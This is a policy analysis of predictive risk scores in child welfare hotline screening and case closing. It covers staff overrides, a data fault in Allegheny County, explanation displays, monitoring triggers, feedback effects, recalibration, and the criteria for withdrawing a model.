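The studies of staff behavior below all concern hotline screening, and their findings may not apply to case closing. A caseworker who has known a family for a year may well trust a score less than a screener who has never met them would.

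### How teams talked about scores

The most direct evidence of how staff use scores comes from Douglas County, which videotaped its screening meetings. Eiermann and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned which teams saw the score. On average, teams spent about 12 minutes on a report, including less than three minutes of initial deliberation.

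Staff paid most attention to very high and very low scores, and readily accepted those that confirmed a decision they had already made. They had little use for mid-range scores, which one worker called "useless". Another called a 12 "a very neutral number". The display also showed the predicted chance of removal, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. Teams could have agreed on a percentage above which to investigate, but they discussed only the scores.

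When a score contradicted their decision, staff usually explained it away. They said that the model gave too much weight to old history, or that it didn't account for the current allegation or the help a family was already getting. They were right that the model left out the current allegation. But other objections were mistaken, because some workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score and this model didn't use them.

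Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. After seeing a score of 16, one team took a second look at an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. In the other case, a team was going to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. When the team saw a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that report and proposed a joint investigation.

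Two changes out of 207 makes such changes look rarer than they were, because only some of the teams could see the score. The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions, but the sample was small. Their estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of a screen-in by about 60 percent, or raising them by about 80 percent. The recordings were made early in the tool's use, and the teams knew that researchers would watch them. A score may also help without changing many decisions, as Grimon and Mills suggest happened in their trial, where teams could choose whether to look at the score.

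### When the displayed scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny let researchers study what staff do when a score is wrong. After the launch in 2016, some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's history, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues, compared the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data.

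Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of the reports that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the others. Investigations led to services for more than half of the families in the first group and 15 percent in the second.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the range. They screened in 66 percent of all reports the system labeled "mandatory", but 57 percent of those that should not have had the label.

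These results are good evidence that staff didn't follow the score blindly, but they apply to a particular kind of error. The fault hid records that screeners could still look up, and most had learned to screen without a tool. Screeners might not notice if a model had the right records but produced the wrong score from them.

The recalculated scores may also exaggerate how well staff did. Some records had changed since the call, including who was listed as the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation led to the change, the recalculated score would reflect information that staff learned only after screening the report in. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

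New staff may be less likely to catch errors in the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Senior workers also screened in far more reports at the same score, so some of their disagreement with the tool may have reflected general caution rather than skill at spotting its mistakes.

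Screeners may have noticed the fault before the county did. In the evaluators' second survey, in early 2017, 15 of 18 screeners said that scores seemed inaccurate at least occasionally, and nine said they told a supervisor when this happened. The fault was affecting scores at the time, but nobody can tell whether those were the scores the screeners doubted. Hornby Zeller Associates recommended that the county "increase user buy-in". It would have been more useful to treat each complaint as a possible fault, have technical staff recalculate the score, and tell the screener what they found.

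### What screeners knew about the tool

In the same survey, 17 of the 18 screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and 16 said they understood the data behind it. But only half were confident in the score's accuracy. Seven always or mostly used it in their recommendations, and five rarely or never did.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners. According to the summary by Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. To work this out, staff reran the tool with slightly different data, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback.

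Staff turnover or changes to the model could explain part of the difference. It is also easy to tick "agree" on a survey, and the interviews are more convincing on this point. Screeners who have to experiment with a tool to find out how it works don't understand it well enough to know when it might be wrong.

Hornby Zeller Associates suggested setting a usage target, such as having 85 percent of screeners always or almost always use the tool in their recommendations. That is a poor target because staff can meet it by agreeing with every score. The agency could instead test whether staff can explain what a score predicts and what it leaves out.

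### Whether overrides correct the model or dilute it

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the GroupLens account, argues that staff correct the model. The researchers compared staff decisions between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the county had automatically screened in every report with a score of 15 or higher. The automatic rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and White children's screen-in rates, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

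The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to redo every calculation in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. The first three rows of the table give the new screen-in rates. The last row gives the share of children whose reports had the "mandatory" flag. This would have been the screen-in rate if the county had screened in only those reports.

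| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Every score of 15 or higher | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Only "mandatory" reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The main finding held up, but it has limits. In the table, the gap with the tool is almost the same as before the tool, so staff mostly avoided adopting the model's larger gap. The size of that larger gap depends on the threshold, however. Screening in every score of 15 or higher would have meant investigating 58 percent of children, well above the share staff screened in. A fairer comparison would use a threshold that produced the same number of investigations. The data also come from version 1, which included the model of further reports that the county later dropped, partly over fairness.

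The accuracy results changed. In the original analysis, the automatic rule was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the rule was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. The researchers no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

Those who think overrides make the model less effective point to the long record of bias and inconsistency in human judgment, which the county's own summary cites. Overriding a good prediction on a hunch makes the decision worse, and if supervisors have different hunches, overrides bring back the inconsistency the tool was meant to reduce.

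But overriding an accurate score can be the right decision. Douglas County teams defended four screen-outs on the grounds that the family already had a social worker involved or that someone had sent the parents to a counselor for drug or alcohol problems. These children may have been at high risk of removal, but another investigation might have added little. Cheng and colleagues found that screeners aim at different outcomes from those the tool predicts, so later removals are an incomplete test of their decisions.

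A better test would be to investigate a random sample of overridden reports. Suppose supervisors follow the high-risk default for 150 reports and override it for 100. The agency randomly picks 50 of the 100 to investigate anyway, without telling investigators which reports were overridden. Among the 150, investigators find that 60 families (40 percent) need services. If they find the same need in only five of the 50 overridden cases (10 percent), supervisors are good at picking out families to leave alone. If they find it in 20 of the 50 (40 percent), the overrides are no better than chance.

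This test would send investigators to some families that a supervisor wanted to leave alone, so it needs an ethical review and a small sample. A less intrusive option is to compare supervisors. If shift schedules determine who handles which report, supervisors who override often and those who rarely do should get similar cases. A difference in how often the children are later treated in hospital for injuries would then suggest whether the extra overrides help or harm. Such injuries are uncommon, so the comparison would need many reports. For either method, the agency needs to record the first recommendation, the score and the reason for the override.

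### Explaining a score to screeners

Showing staff what produced a score can help them judge it. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, to design five displays. Thirteen screeners then tried four of them on up to seven cases each. The cases used real allegations with the names changed, but the data behind the scores were artificial.

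| Display | What it shows | Rated helpful, out of 73 case reviews | Where it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | The facts that raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | Screening |
| Past predictions | Facts about past cases with the same score, and how many ended in removal | 20.5% | Training |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if the facts were different | 16.4% | Supervision |
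| Overall importance | Which predictors matter most across all cases | 0% | Training |
| Similar cases | What happened to families with similar records | Not tested | Later review of unusual scores |

The team left similar cases out of the test because screeners feared the display would encourage them to judge one family by what happened to another. They also worried people would misread the sandbox as advice on what to change in a child's life.

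The case details display lists SHAP values in plain language. It originally showed all of the model's 400-plus predictors, but screeners wanted only the important ones, so the final version shows ten unless the user asks for more. It also merges overlapping predictors, such as a child's exact age and age group, and replaces "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

One screener couldn't see why missing birth dates for two parents would lower a child's risk score. Blank fields like these can cause leakage, so explaining scores to experienced staff may help them find faults that developers missed.

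The study didn't measure whether the display improved screeners' decisions, and their ratings don't show that it did. The most common reason they gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition. An explanation could also make a wrong score more persuasive. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience took the same test and said they had relied heavily on the model in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for screeners. New hires might behave more like the scientists.

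An explanation of the score might have exposed Allegheny's software fault if a screener had seen "no earlier reports" next to a family with a long history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises this possibility, but also the possibility that the explanation would have convinced the screener there was no need to open the family's records. An agency can test which is more likely by adding a few wrong facts to practice cases.

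### Training and peer support

Douglas County required its teams to take three hours of training, but some workers later admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the model used. In Allegheny, screeners found it most helpful to learn how the county would apply the tool and to work through case scenarios. Some also thought intake staff should have tested the tool before launch, or at least had a say in its design.

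Training should cover what the score leaves out, and the agency has to update the training with each version of the model. Version 1 in Allegheny didn't use the current allegation, and one staff member said this "needs to be said often because people forget". Version 2 does use the type of allegation. Staff also need to know that "risk" on the screen means the chance of a later event such as removal, while screeners normally use the word for immediate danger.

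Practice cases can show whether a worker tends to ignore the score or defer to it. The worker decides on each case, sees a score and then decides again. Some scores should be right and others deliberately wrong, for example because the model has matched the child to the wrong father. A worker who never changes a decision is probably ignoring the tool, and one who follows the wrong scores is deferring to it. New staff should first work through a set of cases without scores, because De-Arteaga's team thinks that having screened without the tool helped Allegheny's staff catch errors.

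Screeners also need to learn how their decisions turned out. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners weren't told what happened to families after their recommendations, so they had little chance to improve. In 2024 the county planned a training module for new staff and individual feedback on overrides that might help or hurt performance. The feedback should cover many cases at once, because news of a single injured child could make a screener overcautious for months.

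In Douglas County's meetings, someone could usually explain what the scores meant. An agency can make this a formal role by training one screener on each shift, including nights, to answer questions and report suspected faults. This person shouldn't be the supervisor who evaluates the staff, or staff may hide their doubts.

### Handover from the developers

An outside team built Allegheny's model. An agency that uses outside developers needs staff who can run the model, check it and switch it off after the developers leave. The contract should give the agency the code, the weights, a definition of every predictor and the right to change or stop the model without the developers' permission. The agency should also name the person on call if the system fails at night.

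Before agency staff take over from the developers, both groups should separately score the same 1,000 recent reports and explain every difference. They should also compare scores from the live system with scores recalculated from the original records. In Allegheny, that comparison would probably have exposed the false zeros within weeks.

The handover documents also need to define which reports count in an analysis and how to identify each child. When Stapleton and colleagues reran their study, the county's analysts gave them new rules for excluding reports and a more reliable identification number for children. The share of children screened in had seemed to rise by about ten percentage points after the launch under the old rules, but it hardly changed under the new ones.

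## Monitoring, correcting errors and withdrawing a model

A model can get worse without anyone changing it. The developers trained version 2 of the Allegheny tool on reports that the county received between April 2010 and July 2014, and followed the children's outcomes until July 2016. Amendments to Pennsylvania's child protection law took effect on December 31, 2014. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second study of the tool, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), the amendments altered several features of the reports reaching the hotline. Version 2 went live four years after the amendments, but all the reports used to train it predated them. Drift of this kind is the reason for step 7 of the framework, maintenance and monitoring.

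### A plan for each decision

For both decisions, Chor and colleagues suggest tracking precision, gaps in recall by race and region, agreement between staff decisions and the model's recommendations, and drift in all of these and in the important predictors. They don't say how often to check or what result should lead to action. The table gives suggested answers for a county that receives 1,000 reports a month, flags 200 of them and expects a precision of 30 percent.

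| Hotline measure | How often | Owner | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing scores and blank fields | Daily | Technical staff | Twice the usual share |
| Share of reports flagged | Weekly | Technical staff | Below 12% or above 28% |
| Share of flags that staff override | Monthly | Hotline manager | Ten points from the usual level |
| Precision at the threshold | Quarterly | Analyst outside the hotline | Below 24% |
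| Recall by race and region | Every six months | The same analyst | A gap 12 points wider than at launch |
| Deaths and serious injuries after a screen-out | As they occur | Child safety reviewers | Every case |

The numerical triggers are about three standard errors from the expected value, because chance alone rarely moves a result that far. For precision, which is expected to be 30 percent, a quarter's 600 flags give a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 600), or 1.9 percentage points, so the trigger is about 24 percent. Triggers closer to the expected value would cause too many false alarms. If chance alone set off a trigger 5 percent of the time, an agency that made 240 checks a year would investigate about 12 false alarms.

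A closing model needs a different plan because it has far fewer cases. The plan here assumes 40 exits a month, ten of them flagged, and an expected precision of 35 percent.

| Closing measure | How often | Owner | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing scores and out-of-date fields | Monthly, before the list goes out | Technical staff | Twice the usual share |
| Exits postponed after a high score | Monthly | Foster care manager | Any without a specific danger on file |
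| Days in care after a permanent home is ready | Quarterly | Foster care manager | A rise in two successive quarters |
| Precision at the threshold | Yearly | Analyst outside the foster care unit | Below 22% |
| Recall by race and region | Every three years | The same analyst | A gap 18 points wider than at launch |
| Deaths and serious injuries after closing | As they occur | Child safety reviewers | Every case |

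The recall trigger is very loose because even three years of data contain only about 290 re-entries. An agency of this size could easily miss a 15-point gap between two racial groups, and would be even less likely to notice one between regions. Reading files from each group would be a better safeguard.

### Early warning

Outcome labels arrive too late to catch a sudden fault. If an update to a source system corrupts an important predictor on March 1, 2027, the framework's hotline labels for March reports won't be complete until June 30, after staff have screened about 4,000 reports with faulty scores. The re-entry labels for children who leave care in March won't be complete until March 31, 2028, and by then about 520 children will have gone home. With a two-year label like Allegheny's, the labels for March 2027 would not be complete until 2029.

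Early warning therefore has to come from the data going into the model, the scores coming out, and what staff do with them. A common measure of change in scores is the population stability index. The agency divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases now (a) with its share in a reference period (e):

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Analysts often treat an index below 0.1 as a minor shift and one above 0.25 as a major one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures can be used to test that rule. The two columns are comparable because the researchers applied the later model's scoring to general protective services reports from before the tool's launch.

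| Risk category, as a share of scored children | 2015–16 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk flag | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Low | 14.9% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| High | 25.7% | 28.8% |
| High-risk flag | 22.1% | 27.1% |

The index is only 0.04, yet the tool flagged 50 more children in every 1,000 as high-risk. Investigators would notice that increase long before it showed up clearly in the index, so an agency should track the flagged share separately. The same tables show that about 6 percent of children in the later period have no risk category, compared with 0.2 percent in the earlier one, which is another warning sign.

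Agreement between scores and decisions is harder to interpret. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers mostly disregard mid-range scores, so it is better to track agreement separately at each end of the scale than to use an average, which would hide most of what matters. A sudden fall in agreement may mean staff have spotted a fault, and a steady rise may mean they have stopped questioning the tool.

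### How a deployed model distorts its own results

Once staff act on a model's scores, their actions change the outcomes that the agency uses to judge the model. Suppose 60 of a county's 200 flagged reports would lead to harm if nobody intervened, and the county gives all 200 families help that prevents harm in half of those 60 cases. Precision falls from 30 to 15 percent, although the model ranks families as well as before and the help has prevented harm in 30 cases. An analyst who saw only the precision would recommend replacing the model.

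The opposite can happen if the county judges the model by substantiation. Suppose investigators substantiate 30 percent of the flagged reports they investigate. Before launch, staff screened in 100 of the 200 flagged reports, and investigators substantiated 30. After launch, staff screen in 160 because of the flag, and investigators substantiate 48. The share of flagged reports with a substantiated finding rises from 15 to 24 percent, although neither the families nor the model has changed. Chor and colleagues avoid this error by calculating precision only among screened-in reports, which stays at 30 percent in this example. But that figure will also change if the additional reports are weaker or stronger than the ones staff would have chosen without the flag.

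Both effects may be present in Allegheny. The first row of the next table comes directly from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, and the other rows combine their figures for screened-in and screened-out children.

| Children with a high-risk flag | 2015–16, before the tool | 2019–20, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 51% | 82% |
| Screened in and accepted for services | 24% | 42% |
| Removed from home within 180 days | 9.7% | 8.2% |

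The flag became much more accurate when judged by services and slightly less accurate when judged by removals. The improvement came mostly from more investigations, since the share of investigated children accepted for services rose only from 48 to 51 percent.

Services may have kept some families together, but something else may explain much of the fall in removals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also looked at reports of serious abuse, which the county has to investigate whatever the score. Among children in those reports who had equally high scores, removals fell from 9.2 to 8.2 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the two periods, they estimate that removals fell by 2.7 percentage points among all children screened in from general protective services reports and by 1.5 points among those in serious abuse reports. The pandemic began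 in the middle of the later period, and more than three years separate the two periods, so the tool may not have caused even the difference between these estimates.

Adjustment can also reverse a finding on race. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), the county's summary of the study, reports that differences between White and Black children decreased. The gap in screen-in rates narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points in the adjusted results. But it doubled from 6.7 to 13.5 points in the raw figures, because the rate for Black children rose from 49 to 57 percent while the rate for White children barely changed.

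The adjusted figures control for risk category and other factors. If the score overstates the danger to Black children, controlling for it hides the problem, because it treats their inflated scores as a legitimate reason to investigate them more often. An agency should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted figures and explain the difference.

### Finding outcomes the score hasn't influenced

The cleanest remedy is to keep a small control group permanently. A computer picks, say, 5 percent of families at random, and staff screen their reports without seeing a score. In the county from the earlier example, the model would flag about 120 control reports a year. If its true precision were 30 percent, the precision measured in a single year could fall anywhere between about 22 and 38 percent, so the control group can reveal a slow decline but won't catch a sudden fault. It is also hard to justify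 withholding a score that has been shown to protect children, so the agency should set a date for reviewing whether the control group is still needed.

An agency can estimate how many substantiable reports it misses by investigating a random sample of those it screens out. Suppose staff screen out 6,000 reports a year and the agency investigates 240 of them, chosen at random from those that legally qualify for investigation. If investigators substantiate 12, or 5 percent, the agency can estimate that it missed about 300 substantiable reports that year, with a plausible range of 130 to 470. Without an audit, it could not estimate that number from its own data, because it learns outcomes only for the reports it investigates (the selective labels problem). The audit would, however, require 240 visits to families whom staff had decided to leave alone. Having experienced workers reread the files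 would be less intrusive, but they would see only what the caller reported and what was already in the records.

The third option is to use outcomes recorded outside the agency, such as deaths and injuries treated in hospital. Extra investigations don't directly create these records, but helping families successfully will still reduce their number.

| Remedy | Separates prevention from bad prediction? | Avoids credit for extra investigations? | Main drawback |
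|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | Yes | Yes | Some staff decide without the score |
| Random audits | No | Yes, for the audited reports | Needless visits |
| Outside outcomes | No | Mostly | Serious injuries are rare |

A hotline agency could reasonably combine a control group with hospital records, and use audits when it suspects that staff or the model are missing a particular group. For case-closing decisions, the control group should be caseworkers who don't see the score. It would be indefensible to send randomly chosen children home, or keep them in care, to test a model.

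### Recalibrating, retraining and redesigning

When monitoring finds a real problem, the agency can recalibrate, retrain or redesign the model. Recalibration corrects the probabilities or the threshold but keeps the ranking of families. Retraining calculates new weights from newer cases, with the same label and data sources. Redesign changes what the model predicts, what data it uses or what staff do with the result.

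Recalibration is enough if the event has become rarer among all kinds of families. Suppose the overall rate falls from 10 to 7 percent. The odds fall from 0.10/0.90 to 0.07/0.93, so developers multiply every family's odds by 0.68, which leaves the ranking of families unchanged. A family with a predicted chance of 30 percent has odds of 0.43, which become 0.29, or a chance of about 22 percent.

But if the rate fell because high-scoring families got help, this correction would lower their scores, staff would stop helping some of them, and the harm would return. Developers should calculate the new rate from a control group if they have one.

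Retraining has a similar problem. Allegheny's reports from before August 2016 predate the tool's influence but are increasingly out of date, while newer reports reflect current law and practice along with eight or more years of decisions that the tool helped to shape. A model trained on the newer reports without correction could rate some dangerous families as safe because the agency always helped such families. Developers can add the past score and the agency's response to the data and use methods like Coston's, which estimate risk under a particular decision. Those methods need some similar families who got a different response, and there are few of these when staff nearly always follow a default.

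The Allegheny tool's published history consists mostly of redesigns and changes to the rules:

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1, with separate models of removal and further reports | Launch |
| December 2018 | Version 2, with removal as the only outcome, different predictors, and LASSO | Redesign |
| By April 2019 | A default to screen out the lowest-risk reports | Rule change |
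| October 2019 | "Substantial systematic changes", including a new definition of low risk | Rule change, possibly more |

Allegheny County's report on version 1 lists a "six month rebuild" among the next steps, but version 1 stayed in use for more than two years. Version 2 used no reports newer than July 2014, so replacing the model did little to update the training data. The county documented the reasons for most of the changes, so readers can tell which results belong to which version. Every agency should log the version, threshold and display rules with each score.

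The amount of checking should depend on how much the model changes. Technical staff can put a recalibrated model into use once a second person has checked their work. A retrained model needs new tests on later cases and a short silent run, with its scores hidden from staff. A redesigned model should go back to the families and staff who reviewed the original, and probably needs another trial.

### What the 2026 federal grants require

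The Children's Bureau requires every grant recipient to monitor its model continuously. Each recipient's plan must explain how the agency will recalibrate the model, how it will set and evaluate risk thresholds, whether those thresholds suit the jurisdiction, and what opportunities staff will have for "clinical overrides". Recipients must also submit performance reports twice a year, and the bureau reviews and approves the planning stages before implementation begins.

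The notice defines recalibration as "re-examining the relative weights of the variables", which is closer to what statisticians call retraining. A recipient should therefore say which of the two it plans to do, and when. The terms let the agency decide how often to run checks and don't require it to name results that would end the project.

The grants end in September 2029. For even one group's outcomes to be complete by then, a model that predicts re-entry within one year would have to be in use for children leaving care by September 2028, and a model that predicts removal within two years would have to be in use by September 2027. The bureau asks for a plan to sustain the project after the grant ends, and an agency should make sure the plan includes funding for monitoring as well as software.

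Indiana is using its grant to match children with foster families. The agency's chief of staff told Focal News that people will review the matches and override unsuitable ones. The agency should record each override too, because a match that staff rejected has no outcome to learn from.

### When a child is harmed

Chor and colleagues want agencies to include the model in the reviews they already carry out when a child is harmed after a screen-out or a case closing. They describe the procedures but don't say who should be responsible. The agency should make one senior official responsible, whatever a vendor's contract says, because the agency made the decision.

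Reviewers need the score as staff saw it, the model version, the records behind it and the reason for any override. They should then recalculate the score from correct data. The result points to different repairs:

| What reviewers find | What to repair |
|---|---|
| The records were wrong or missing | The data, and every other score the fault affected |
| The records were right but the score was low | Possibly the model, if similar cases show the same pattern |
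| The score was high but staff screened out the report or closed the case | Training, staffing or the override rules |
| Staff responded but the help failed | Services |

Some low-scoring children will be harmed even if every probability is right, so a single tragedy can't show that a model is bad. Suppose the agency expects five serious injuries a year among low-scoring children. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about one year in four, but 15 or more in fewer than one year in a thousand. The agency should investigate each injury and judge the model on the yearly total.

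Reviews that start only after an injury will push an agency toward caution. Chor and colleagues also count delayed permanency as an error with real consequences, so reviewers should regularly examine cases where a child stayed in care long after a home was ready. They should do the same for investigations that were prompted by a high score but found nothing.

Some protections should not depend on the score. When the tool launched, Allegheny required a field screen for a family's fourth report in two years if nobody had investigated the earlier ones. Such a rule can catch a family that the model has repeatedly scored too low.

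### Correcting records and telling families

When staff find a wrong record, they should correct it in the source system, since a change made only to the score will disappear at the next update. Technical staff then need to look for other families whose records have the same error and rescore their reports. After an error like Allegheny's false zeros, staff need to go back to the reports they screened out and check whether any of those children still need a visit. Families whose scores were too high also deserve a correction, particularly if an investigation is still open.

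Parents are often the best people to spot a mistake, such as another man's jail record in the father's file, but they can't report it if they don't know a score exists. States that receive federal child abuse grants must already let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect. A hotline score comes before any finding, so that right may not help a family whose investigation ended without a finding.

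In a workable procedure, the investigator would give parents a short written notice at the first visit. It would state that the agency uses a predictive model, what the score estimates and how to request the records behind it. The agency would remove anything that could identify the caller before releasing those records. If a parent brought a challenge, someone who had no part in the original decision would answer it within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, and have the power to correct the record and request a new decision.

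Notifying families whose reports were screened out is harder. Many never learn that anyone called, and a letter from a child welfare agency could frighten them or lead them to look for the caller. A public notice and a right to request one's own records would be less intrusive, but few people would use them.

At case closing, parents and older children should get the notice before the hearing, while they and their lawyers can still challenge a mistake. Recourse can also include help, such as the extra outreach Chor and colleagues suggest for a child who missed out on services because of an error the agency can trace to the model.

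### Illinois and Oregon

Illinois dropped its model in December 2017. A private contractor had built it from the state's records to identify children under investigation who were at risk of death or serious injury within two years. According to Chor and colleagues, the model labeled too many children as high-risk and missed some who went on to suffer severe harm. The Chicago Tribune reported that the model gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury. If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 would have been killed or badly hurt within two years. A simple calibration check on old cases should have exposed the problem before launch. The method was secret, which made it harder for anyone outside the company to find the cause.

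Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool, modeled partly on Allegheny's, in 2018 and stopped using it at the end of June 2022. The Associated Press reported that officials told staff of the decision in May, a few weeks after the AP published an investigation into racial disparities and the Allegheny tool. Oregon said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated, and it switched to Structured Decision Making, a checklist. Because the state's stated reason was fairness, the decision is weak evidence of how accurately the tool ranked children. Switching to a checklist may not reduce disparities, and Oregon would have to measure them the same way before and after the switch to find out.

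These cases suggest some conditions that an agency could write down before launch. It should suspend the model immediately if:

- it can't reproduce the scores or get access to the method and data behind them;
- a fault has affected scores and technical staff can't yet tell which ones.

It should withdraw the model if a repair has failed and:

- outcomes in the control group are still far from the predicted probabilities, or the model ranks families no better than a simple rule;
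- differences between groups exceed the limit that the agency and its reviewers set in advance;
- at closing, children spend longer in care without any fall in re-entries or injuries.

Low agreement between staff and the score is not enough reason to withdraw a model, because a score can be useful even if it rarely changes a decision. If staff ignore the score and a trial also finds no benefit to children, the agency should stop paying for it.

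The agency needs a tested way to screen hotline calls without the model, because calls will keep coming on the day it is switched off and new staff may never have screened without it. The agency should also keep the old scores, code and decision records for as long as it keeps the case files, because a parent, a court or a former foster child may ask years later why it made a decision.
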